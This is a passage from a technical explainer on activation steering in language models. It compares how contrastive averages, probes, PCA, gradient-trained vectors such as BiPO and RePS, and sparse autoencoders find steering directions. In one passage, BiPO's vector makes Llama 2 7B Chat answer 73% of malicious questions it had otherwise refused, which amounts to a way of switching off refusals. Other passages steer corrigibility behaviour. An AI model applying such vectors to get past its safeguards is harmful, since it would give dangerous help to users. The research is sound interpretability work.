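# Input reading, output optimisation and unsupervised feature learning: three ways to find a steering direction, and whether they share a principle

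## What is activation steering, and what does the three-way taxonomy sort?

Activation steering, also called activation engineering, is a family of techniques for changing what a large language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. These techniques usually leave the model's trained weights unchanged. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less finds a change in those internal numbers that is associated with less flattery, then applies it each time the model produces a word. Representation engineering is a slightly broader term that also covers methods that edit the weights for the same purpose.

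Two older ways to adapt a finished model are fine-tuning, which means training it further so that its weights change, and prompting, which means adding instructions to its input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) likens fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to picking a different starting point in it, and steering to deflecting the path across it. Steering is easy to undo because the original model returns as soon as the change to its activations stops. The idea predates chatbots. Researchers had found that moving an image generator's internal code along a fixed direction could alter a facial expression, and in 2017 Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a text model whose value they could fix to set the sentiment of the writing.

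There are now dozens of steering methods, and they find the change to make in quite different ways. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and sorts the methods into three families: input reading, output optimisation and unsupervised feature learning. Researchers disagree about whether all three families find the same kind of thing. Understanding the disagreement requires some idea of what goes on inside the model.

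### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work as two additions. If x is the vector on arrival, then

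x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward block works on each position alone. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as most accounts do.)

Each block adds its result to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of every block so far (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

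An activation here is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Most steering methods use activations from the residual stream, though some use the output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. The stream is an attractive place to intervene because every head and neuron takes its input from it and adds its output back, so a vector added at layer 15 becomes part of the input to every later layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a wide radio band on which components transmit and receive at their own frequencies.

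### What adding a vector does

The commonest form of steering is a single addition. At a chosen layer, the activation a becomes

a + αv

where v is the steering vector, of the same length as a, and α is a number called the strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour that v stands for, and a negative α pushes away from it.

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), the paper on IBM's software toolkit of the same name, gives an example with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model. The researchers computed a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to think, from pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They then gave the model a prompt in which a user introduces herself as a renowned researcher with a firm view and asks whether it agrees with a related claim. Without steering, the model chose "Agree" and cited her profile.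 With the vector added at layer 15 at a strength of −10, it replied that it had no personal opinions and that the field had no consensus.

How far to push is a separate choice from which way. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed it in a simplified model where one matrix turns the activation straight into logits. Their v is the average activation on contexts that show the concept minus the average on contexts that do not. In this model, adding αv raises the logit of each token z by αM(z), give or take a constant that is the same for all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. The steered probability of z is then proportional to

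p(z) · exp(αM(z))

where p(z) is its unsteered probability. A token gains as α rises for as long as its M(z) exceeds the average of M under the current probabilities. But that average keeps climbing too, since steering shifts weight to tokens with high M, and so almost every token's probability reaches a peak and then falls. Tokens that belong to the concept peak later than the rest. Only those with the very highest M(z) keep gaining, and at extreme strengths they crowd out everything else.

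So there is a usable middle range, in which the concept's tokens have the advantage and the model can still produce varied text. The peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, which is a reason to doubt that one α will suit every prompt. The theorem assumes a very simple model, in which each concept is its own separate list of tokens and no context mixes two concepts, but the researchers also checked its predictions on eleven real language models. They cite a finding by Stickland and colleagues that strong steering sometimes harmed a model about as much as halving its pre-training compute. Miehling and colleagues found a similar middle range with a method that rescales attention scores instead of adding a vector. Past a strength of roughly 10 to 15, the model wrote worse and also followed instructions less well, even though the steering was meant to improve instruction following.

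### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why such a crude operation can change something as abstract as flattery is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in activation space (the space of all possible activations at a given layer), and the intensity of a concept corresponds to how far the activation lies along its direction. If this is right, adding αv strengthens or weakens a concept and should leave others mostly unchanged.

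According to Ostermann and colleagues, Park and colleagues made the hypothesis precise in 2024 by giving it two definitions, one connected to detecting a concept with a linear classifier and the other to steering. They also showed that a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors unifies the two. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Linear classifiers can pick many concepts out of activations, and Wehner and colleagues count the success of steering as further support, but they also cite a study by Engels and colleagues that found days of the week arranged in a circle. Ostermann and colleagues make a weaker claim, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice. That seems to be about as much as the evidence supports, so a vector that steers well is only modest evidence that the model stores the concept as that vector.

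### A pipeline with two steps

Wehner and colleagues describe every method as a pipeline of identification followed by control. Identification takes a model M and a set of strings S and returns a concept operator:

identification(M, S) → o

The strings may be positive examples of the concept, negative ones, neutral ones, or strings whose relation to the concept nobody knows. The operator o is whatever object the method uses to stand for the concept. Usually it is a vector, but it can be a matrix or a matrix and a vector together. Control then puts the operator to work on new inputs through a steering function F, which takes an activation and returns a changed one:

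F(a, o) → a*

Addition is the most common steering function. Others remove the part of the activation *a* that lies along *o*, rotate *a* towards a target direction, or multiply *a* by a matrix. Control can also act on the weights, which is sometimes equivalent to steering activations. For example, adding a fixed vector to a feed-forward block's output has exactly the same effect as changing the block's bias, which is one of its weights.

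The three families are three ways of doing the identification step.

Input reading feeds the model texts whose relation to the concept is known, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the activations. It then derives the operator by comparing the two sets, most simply by subtracting one set's average activation from the other's.

Output optimisation starts with a method for scoring the model's outputs. An algorithm, usually gradient descent, then adjusts the operator until the steered model's outputs score well.

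Unsupervised feature learning finds a large set of directions in activations collected without choosing a concept first. It usually uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A person or another language model then looks for the direction that matches the desired concept.

Wehner and colleagues place eight prototype methods in this scheme:

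| Method | Family | Concept operator | What control changes | First proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) | Input reading | Vector | Activations | High-level behaviours |
| Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) | Input reading | Vector | Weights | High-level behaviours |
| Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) | Input reading | One vector per chosen attention head | Activations | Truthfulness |
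| Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) | Input reading | Two matrices | Activations | High-level behaviours |
| Minimally Modified Counterfactuals (MiMiC) | Input reading | Matrix and vector | Activations | Removing bias and toxicity |
| Low-rank Linear Subspace Representation Finetuning (LoReFT) | Output optimisation | Two matrices and a vector | Activations and weights | Task performance |
| Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO) | Output optimisation | Vector | Activations | Matching human preferences |
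| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Unsupervised feature learning | Vector | Activations | Abstract features |

A method's family does not determine its entries in the columns to the right. CAA and LoRRA both read a vector off contrasting inputs, but CAA adds it to the activations while LoRRA trains a small set of extra weights to imitate the addition. SEA and MiMiC belong to the same family as CAA but produce no single vector to add. CAA, BiPO and an SAE belong to different families, but each produces a vector that the same line of code can add.

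That last point needs a qualification for SAEs. Wehner and colleagues treat an SAE feature as belonging to the autoencoder's much larger space, so steering with it means translating each activation into that space and back, with some loss. Zhang and colleagues steer in the residual stream directly. Each SAE feature has a column in the autoencoder's output matrix that is the same length as the residual stream, so they add a weighted sum of these columns to the activation. Their survey uses the same update rule for SAE features as for the difference between two averages.

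### Other ways to sort the same methods

Sorting methods by how they identify a direction is one choice among several. Ostermann and colleagues sort them almost the same way, into difference-based, optimisation-based and dictionary-learning methods. Zhang and colleagues sort by the operation performed. They group vectors from contrasting averages with vectors from SAEs under "vector arithmetic", but put scaling one SAE feature up or down under "amplitude manipulation".

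Miehling and colleagues sort methods by where in the model they intervene. Input controls rewrite the prompt, structural controls change the weights or architecture, state controls change activations or attention while the model runs, and output controls change how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. CAA and ITI are both state controls in this scheme.

The words "input" and "output" mean different things in the two schemes. Wehner and colleagues use them for the source of information about the concept, either texts fed to the model or scores on texts it produces, while Miehling and colleagues use them for the place where the change happens. CAA is an input-reading method but not an input control, because it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. BiPO learns its vector from preferences about outputs but adds it in the middle of the network, which would make it a state control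 too.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), an evaluation suite that compares 23 methods, sorts them in another way, by how much computation goes into finding the intervention. Optimisation-free methods calculate the intervention from activation statistics or take it from an already trained SAE. Directly optimised methods train it for a specific concept. Hypernetwork methods train one shared network that produces an intervention from a plain-language description. Prompting and fine-tuning serve as baselines.

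This scheme splits the input-reading methods into two groups. The difference between two averages is grouped with SAE features, since neither needs fresh training for the concept. ITI and linear probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a concept from activations, are grouped with LoReFT, even though probe training doesn't use the model's output and LoReFT trains almost entirely on it. Both this scheme and the three-way taxonomy are valid, but they sort methods by different criteria, so any claim that two methods are the same kind of thing has to specify in which respect.

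### Four things the families could share

The present argument began with a claim in *ODESTEER*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt Wehner and colleagues' three families but object that they rest on "fundamentally different principles", which makes the methods hard to compare. They then propose a common account of input reading and output optimisation, built on a barrier function, which is positive for activations in the desired region and negative for those outside it. The account does not cover unsupervised feature learning, the third family.

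"Principle" could mean several things here, and they come apart.

The families could share the operation they apply to the activation at run time. Methods that yield a vector clearly do, since they all use a + αv. But this similarity means little. Yang and colleagues include a control in which they shuffle the training examples at random, subtract one average from the other, and add the result. This control uses the same operation as CAA but has nothing else important in common with it.

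The three approaches could share an objective, meaning the quantity that the search for v maximises or minimises, whether or not it is written down. An SAE's training objective rewards reconstructing activations accurately from few entries, without reference to any concept, while BiPO's rewards preferred answers. These objectives seem far apart, but procedures that look different can turn out to maximise the same quantity.

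The methods could share the direction they find. This can be tested by computing the angle between the vectors that two methods produce for one concept at one layer. Different objectives can have the same solution, and one objective can give different solutions on different examples.

Finally, the methods could share a mechanism inside the model, meaning the heads and neurons that respond to the added vector and carry its effect to the output. If two methods produce the same vector, and it is added at the same layer and strength on the same prompt, the mechanism must be the same, because the computation doesn't depend on where the vector came from. Different vectors can also share a mechanism. If no later part of the model takes input from a direction u, then v and v + u point in different directions but have identical effects, leaving normalisation aside.

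Zhao and colleagues' complaint is about objectives, such as contrasting two sets of activations or raising a score, and the barrier function also addresses objectives. A common objective for those two families would not tell us whether their vectors line up in a real model. If feature learning has no such objective, its vectors might still point the same way as theirs or act through the same heads.

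## How do input-reading methods find a direction, and what do they assume?

Wehner and colleagues split input reading into three steps: constructing the inputs, collecting the activations and calculating the concept operator. Papers tend to focus on the calculation, but the choice of texts and token positions can change the result just as much.

### Building the contrast

CAA uses multiple-choice questions as inputs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took most of these questions from a set Anthropic had published for testing models. One question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Answering yes counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The researchers made two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the target answer and the other with the letter of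 the opposite answer. The copies differ only in that letter, so whatever they have in common should cancel when the researchers subtract one copy's activation from the other's.

The answer letter doesn't cancel, so if the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter A. Wehner and colleagues therefore advise randomising the order of the options. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, the points always grouped by letter, and from about a third of the way through the layers they also grouped by behaviour. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the grouping by behaviour appeared abruptly at layer 10.

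To find a direction for honesty, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, vary an instruction instead of an answer. The model processes the same statement twice, once after being told to play an honest person and once after being told to play a dishonest one. For concepts that come in degrees, such as risk, they put a scenario into a template that ends just before the model would state the amount of risk. By default they don't label the scenarios but pair them at random, relying on the two in a pair to differ in the concept by chance.

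Researchers need to choose the negative texts as carefully as the positive ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish negatives that express the opposite concept from negatives picked at random. Subtracting sad texts from happy ones gives a vector from sadness to happiness, while subtracting random texts gives one from ordinary writing to happiness, and the two vectors may point in different directions.

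### Recording the activations

The researcher then runs every text through the model and saves the activations from a chosen layer, component and token position. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, tried every layer, and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Zou and colleagues usually record at the last token of the template, but for behaviours such as lying they record at every response token.

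ITI works on attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) reorganised TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. They recorded the output of every head at the last token of each pair and trained a separate probe on each head. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly, while many others were no more accurate than chance. ITI therefore changes only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in one main set-up.

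### Computing the vector

Write a⁺ and a⁻ for activations on positive and negative texts, and μ₊ and μ₋ for their averages. CAA's vector is the difference in means:

v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻) over all pairs = μ₊ − μ₋

How the texts are paired makes no difference to this result, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

A logistic-regression probe estimates the probability that an activation came from a positive text as

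p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·a))

and training adjusts the weights θ until these probabilities fit the labels. There is one weight for each number in the activation, so θ can double as a steering vector. ITI adds ασθ to the output of each chosen head, where σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θ.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the paired differences d = a⁺ − a⁻, after rescaling each difference to a standard length:

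v = the unit vector u for which the variance of u·d is largest

PCA can't distinguish v from −v, so the researcher has to choose the sign afterwards using labels. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips v if the negative activations have a higher average projection onto it than the positive ones.

### One dataset, three answers

A small example shows how much the results of these formulas can differ. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the positive activations average (2, 1) while the negative ones average (0, 0). Both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, diag(4, 0.25), so within each class the two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

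The difference in means is (2, 1).

With unlimited training data, the ideal probe multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, giving (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). (This is also the direction in which the log-density ratio, the logarithm of how much more likely an activation is under the positive examples than the negative ones, rises fastest.) The probe gives most of the weight to the second number because it is much less noisy. The gap of 1 there is two standard deviations, while the gap of 2 on the first number is only one. The probe's direction is about 56 degrees from the difference in means, a cosine of about 0.55.

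For PCA, the researcher pairs each positive activation with a random negative one. The differences average (2, 1), with variances of 8 and 0.5. Standard PCA first subtracts the average, which here is what the researcher is looking for. The remaining variation is mostly in the first number, so PCA returns (1, 0).

| Method | Direction | Accuracy when used to classify | Distance left between the averages after the best push |
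|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 1) | 73% | 0 |
| Ideal probe | (0.5, 4) | 87% | 1.86 |
| Centred principal component | (1, 0) | 69% | 1 |

The last column gives the smallest distance between the negative and positive averages that can be reached by pushing the negative average along each direction. The starting distance is 2.24. The probe's direction separates the classes best, but even the best push along it leaves the averages further apart than the other directions do. The table can't show which direction would change a model's behaviour most, because the example doesn't include any behaviour.

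Implementation details can change these answers. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference before applying PCA, so the average is close to zero and centring removes almost nothing. One variant in EasySteer has the same effect because it measures both activations in a pair from their midpoint. In the example, either change gives roughly (1, 0.18), ignoring the rescaling. That is still far from (2, 1), because random pairing leaves so much noise in the differences. Closely matched pairs would cancel much of that noise, and Zou and colleagues report better results when the texts in a pair differ only in the concept.

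The direction a probe finds depends on how long it trains. Im and Li (2025) show in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that when the weights start near zero, the first training step points roughly along the difference in means, and later steps can move the weights away from that direction. In this example, a probe that stops training early would find a direction near (2, 1), and one that trains to the end would find a direction near (0.5, 4).

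MiMiC matches the spread of the two classes as well as their averages. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, first asked which affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) gives the negative activations the same average as the positive ones while changing them as little as possible. The answer is to add μ₊ − μ₋, which gives CAA's vector a second justification. They then required the covariances to match too. The solution replaces each negative activation a with Wa + b, where

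W = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2)

b = μ₊ − Wμ₋

and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. When these are equal, as in the example, W does nothing and MiMiC also adds (2, 1). If the positive class had a variance of 1 on the first number instead of 4, MiMiC would halve that number before adding the shift. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) draws the same lesson, that difference in means implicitly assumes equal covariances.

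The input-reading methods use the same source of information but optimise different objectives. Difference in means minimises a squared distance, a probe minimises a classification loss, and PCA maximises a variance. A principle that unites this family with another would first have to reconcile these three objectives.

### The case for difference in means

Im and Li argue that difference in means is the right choice. They score a vector v by the average squared distance between each positive activation and its negative partner after steering:

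average of ‖a⁺ − (a⁻ + v)‖²

The fixed vector closest to a set of differences, in this sense, is their average, so the best v is μ₊ − μ₋ whatever the shape of the data. This is true almost by definition, because the criterion measures how closely v moves negative activations onto positive ones. A probe would be the best choice if the criterion measured classification instead. The theorem doesn't show that a model with steered activations will behave as it does on positive texts, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

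Im and Li compared the methods on Llama 2 7B Chat with seven behaviours, always steering the residual stream at layer 13. On multiple-choice questions, difference in means gave the target answer the highest average probability for all seven. For corrigibility the figures were 86% with difference in means, 79% with a probe and 64% with PCA on the paired differences. For self-awareness they were 65%, 40% and 36%. Plots of the corrigibility activations showed that PCA did badly because the positive and negative examples differed mostly along a line nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

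The results were more mixed when GPT-4 rated the model's free-form answers. Difference in means had the largest effect for four behaviours, and the probe did for the other three. For corrigibility, the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting the vector was 7.6 points for the probe and 2.3 for difference in means.

Some of the probe's deficit in the multiple-choice comparison may also come from the length of its vector. For corrigibility, that vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter, and Im and Li tried strengths only up to 3.

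Li and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the strength separately for each direction. They scored LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA by multiplying its rate of truthful answers by its rate of informative ones. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the difference in means. In nearly all their other experiments, they ran ITI with probes to choose the heads and the difference in means to choose the direction. Their test is better evidence for the difference in means than Im and Li's theorem, although it covers only one concept in one model.

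Im and Li found that adding the difference-in-means vector made the target answer less likely on questions where the unsteered model already favoured it. The probability fell for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. On the same questions, the probe's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. Difference in means still did better overall because it helped so much on the other questions.

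The two-dimensional example suggests a reason. Adding (2, 1) moves the negative cloud onto the positive one, but it also moves the positive cloud to an average of (4, 2), where there were few examples of either class. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies the same weakness in CAA, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. MiMiC, as Singh and colleagues define it, leaves positive activations unchanged, but it needs a way to tell which activations are positive while the model is running.

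### Does the text call up the concept?

All of these methods assume three things. First, the texts evoke the concept where the researcher records activations. Second, the contrast isolates the concept from everything else that differs between the texts. Third, adding the direction that separates the two sets of activations changes the model's behaviour.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters where the recording is made. They used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen series. Their 20 targets fell into four groups: mentioning an everyday thing such as coffee, adopting a style or mood, refusing to answer, and talking nonsense. They built each vector from 16 prompts, then steered the model on unrelated questions. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained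 readable, so repetition such as "cat cat cat" counted as a failure.

The researchers kept the steering operation the same and varied only the source of the activations. These are the success rates, averaged over the three models and up to five ways of computing the vector:

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
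| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Texts that consist entirely of the target behaviour gave the worst vectors. The best vectors came from the last token of a prompt that requests the behaviour without giving an example. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations occur when the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than after the behaviour has appeared.

They checked this with 16 tasks in which the two moments are easy to separate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Activations recorded after "big", when the model was about to write "small", steered far better than activations averaged over a text that already contained "small". They also took vectors from texts with an instruction, a question and an answer, and removed the component along a direction found just before the behaviour. Success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma, from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen and from 0.23 to 0.15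 in Llama. Answer texts therefore seem to work partly because a model in the middle of a cheerful answer is also about to write more cheerful text.

The scores in the table are the best that Ye and colleagues found over a range of layers and strengths, which inflates the score for every condition. When they chose these settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the last token of the instruction-and-question prompts still scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than averaged answers. This is some evidence against CAA's choice to record at a token that already gives the answer. But it isn't a direct test of CAA's format, because after a single-letter answer the model might still be about to explain or act on its choice.

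### Does the contrast isolate it?

Ye and colleagues also measured how much of an activation is unrelated to the target. Some of their prompts contained an instruction, three worked examples and a final question with an unfinished answer, such as one that stops just before the word "dog". They compared the final activation for the whole prompt with the final activation for just the last question and its unfinished answer. The cosine similarity was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, so much of the activation, at least in Gemma and Qwen, came from the local wording.

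Subtracting the activation for the shortened prompt removes that shared part. In Gemma, success was 0.29 when the researchers subtracted nothing, 0.60 when they subtracted ordinary negative examples, and 0.86 when they subtracted the shortened prompts. The corresponding figures were 0.17, 0.35 and 0.55 for Llama, and 0.41, 0.58 and 0.73 for Qwen. The vectors were computed as averages in every case, so these gains came from a better contrast.

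### Does what separates the classes move behaviour?

Even a careful contrast doesn't make every behaviour steerable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that CAA worked well on some of these datasets and badly on others, and that a vector with a good average effect could have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

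Braun found that steering was less reliable when the differences a⁺ − a⁻ in the training activations pointed in many directions, and when the two classes overlapped along the line between their averages. A researcher can check for both problems before steering. The two-dimensional example has both. With random pairing, about one in five of its differences has a negative dot product with (2, 1).

The link between separation and reliability gives some support to the assumption that what separates the classes also moves behaviour, but it is a correlation across datasets. Li and colleagues' results suggest the assumption has limits. The probe's weights gave the direction that best separated true from false answers, yet steering along it raised their score by only about 4 points. They also found that a probe could identify the truth from LLaMA-7B's activations 40 percentage points more often than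 the model gave it, so information can be present in the activations without controlling the answer.

Braun attributes the failures to one straight direction being too simple for many behaviours. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for this. Its method sorts the positive and negative activations at each chosen head into a few clusters, matches the clusters, and computes a difference in means for each match. While the model runs, the method uses whichever difference best suits the current activation. On TruthfulQA, this improved the combined truth and informativeness score by an average of 9.9% over the best method that used the same operator for every input. A difference in means can still be computed when a concept occupies several regions of activation space, but it may be a poor guide from any one region to another.

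Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to work better or worse on the same datasets. So one formula applied to one behaviour can give different directions, depending on the prompts. An angle between vectors from two different families will be hard to interpret without knowing how large the angles are within each family.

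## How do output-optimisation methods find a direction, and what do they assume?

Output optimisation works back from behaviour, adjusting the concept operator until the steered model's outputs score well. Wehner and colleagues write the general problem as

o* = the operator o that minimises L(M(F(a, o)))

where F is the steering function, M is the model that turns the steered activations into an output, and L is a loss, a number that is low when the output is good. The model's weights stay frozen. If the operator is a single vector, training adjusts only a few thousand numbers in a model that has billions.

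The score usually comes from the probability that the steered model gives to a text someone has already written. Wehner and colleagues also describe a method by Cai and colleagues in which the score comes from the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether an output fits the concept.

### From the output back to the vector

During training, most of these methods don't let the model write freely. They feed it a question followed by a prepared answer, and calculate how probable the steered model makes each token of that answer. One training step then works like this:

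1. Add αv to the activations at the chosen layer, run the later layers, and note the probability p of each correct next token. The loss is the sum of −log p over the answer.
2. Find how the loss changes with each logit. For the correct token the derivative is p − 1, and for any other token it is that token's probability.
3. Carry these derivatives back through the later layers with the chain rule. At the steered layer this gives one vector gₜ for each position t, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in the activation there.
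4. Add up these vectors. Because the same αv went in at every position, the gradient for v is α Σₜ gₜ.
5. Replace v with v − ηα Σₜ gₜ, where η is a small step size, and repeat with other examples.

Steps 3 to 5 don't involve the layers below the steered one. The layers above it determine every gₜ, so v depends on how those layers respond to a push, information that input reading doesn't collect.

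### The two-dimensional example, with a response

The earlier example had two clouds of activations but no behaviour. Suppose now that the later layers turn each activation into some output y, and that y rises by g₁ for each unit added to the first number and by g₂ for each unit added to the second. A push v changes y by

g·v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂

Among pushes of length 1, the best one points along g, which is the vector that backpropagation computes. Here is how the directions from the earlier example compare with it when the output depends on only one of the two numbers:

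| Push of length 1 | Effect if only the first number matters | Effect if only the second number matters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Ideal probe, (0.12, 0.99) | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Centred principal component, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Output optimisation | 1, using (1, 0) | 1, using (0, 1) |

Output optimisation scores highest in both columns because the table measures what it maximises. Difference in means similarly came top when Im and Li scored vectors by squared distance. The probe's direction is almost perfect in one column and almost useless in the other, but the activations are the same in both, so a researcher cannot tell from the reading data which column applies.

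The example also shows why these methods must limit the size of the push. With a linear response, doubling v doubles the effect, so an unrestricted search would keep increasing v indefinitely.

### Making one text likely

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used the simplest loss. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they looked for the vector v that maximises

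Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, v)

They did this separately for each sentence, using the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they added the vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly. At layer 6 of 12, the average score was 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is an exact match.

BLEU depended heavily on where the vector was added, falling to 34 at the token embeddings and to 7 just before the final matrix. A fixed vector added just before the final matrix changes each token's logit by the same amount at every position, so it can make certain words more likely but can't set their order.

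Wehner and colleagues note that vectors encoding a single sentence fail to generalise to new inputs, so later methods train one vector on many examples of a concept. Their survey also covers Konen and colleagues, who instead averaged the vectors for separate sentences.

### Preferring one answer to another

Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, rewards the wanted answer and penalises the unwanted one, whereas likelihood training only rewards the wanted answer. Each training example has a question q, a complete answer r⁺ that shows the target behaviour, and a complete answer r⁻ that shows the opposite.

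Cao and colleagues were reacting to a problem with CAA, the input-reading method that records activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. One of CAA's questions asks whether to keep some buried gold secret from the authorities. Cao and colleagues appended the letter for keeping it secret, added CAA's vector, and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The model advised against keeping the gold. So the activation that was supposed to represent wealth-seeking came just before text that argued against it. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the useful activations occur just before a behaviour.

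To write BiPO's loss, let p_v be the steered model's probability for an answer and p the unsteered model's. Then

Δ(v) = log[p_v(r⁺|q) / p(r⁺|q)] − log[p_v(r⁻|q) / p(r⁻|q)]

loss = average of −log σ(dβΔ(dv))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training may move the model from its original behaviour. The method draws the sign d at random as +1 or −1. When d is −1, it subtracts v and rewards the opposite answer, so the same vector has to work both when added and when subtracted.

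BiPO starts with v at zero, where the steered and unsteered models agree and Δ is 0. The gradient of the loss there is −β/2 times the average of

∇log p_v(r⁺|q) − ∇log p_v(r⁻|q)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to v. Apart from the optimiser's rescaling, the first step therefore follows an average over positive answers minus an average over negative ones. That is the same form as the difference in means, but with gradients in place of activations.

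The results suggest that BiPO found an effective direction that CAA missed. Llama 2 7B Chat answered none of a set of malicious questions, with or without CAA's vector, but answered 73% of them with BiPO's vector added. Cao and colleagues found that the model's continuations contradicted the appended answer in nearly all the training pairs for this behaviour.

BiPO did badly in a later test on concepts that a model would rarely bring up itself. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, give the example of mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They suspect that comparing every answer with the unsteered model holds BiPO back in such cases. Their own method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops those ratios and averages over the length of each answer:

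Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|r⁺|) log p_v(r⁺|q) − (1/|r⁻|) log p_v(r⁻|q)

β⁺ = the larger of 1 and log p(r⁻|q) − log p(r⁺|q)

In this case r⁺ is an answer that includes the concept, r⁻ is an ordinary answer, and |r| is the number of tokens in r. The less likely the unsteered model is to write r⁺, the more weight RePS gives it. (So the unsteered model does still have a role, despite the method's name.)

RePS also trains for suppression, but without subtracting v. It removes whatever positive component the activation has along v:

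a − (max(0, a·v) / ‖v‖²) v

A second term, Δ⁻, rewards the ordinary answer over the answer containing the concept, and the full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). BiPO assumes that −v produces the opposite behaviour, whereas RePS makes the weaker assumption that a model without the component along v will behave normally.

### Edits that depend on the activation

Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT (LoReFT), from *ReFT* (2024), learns an edit that varies with the activation:

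F(a) = a + Rᵀ(Wa + b − Ra)

R is a matrix with a few perpendicular rows of length 1, which span a small subspace. Ra gives the coordinates of the activation a in that subspace. The edit replaces them with Wa + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If W equals R, the edit just adds the fixed vector Rᵀb, so ordinary steering is a special case. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the correct answers to a task likely, using the same loss as in the step-by-step account above.

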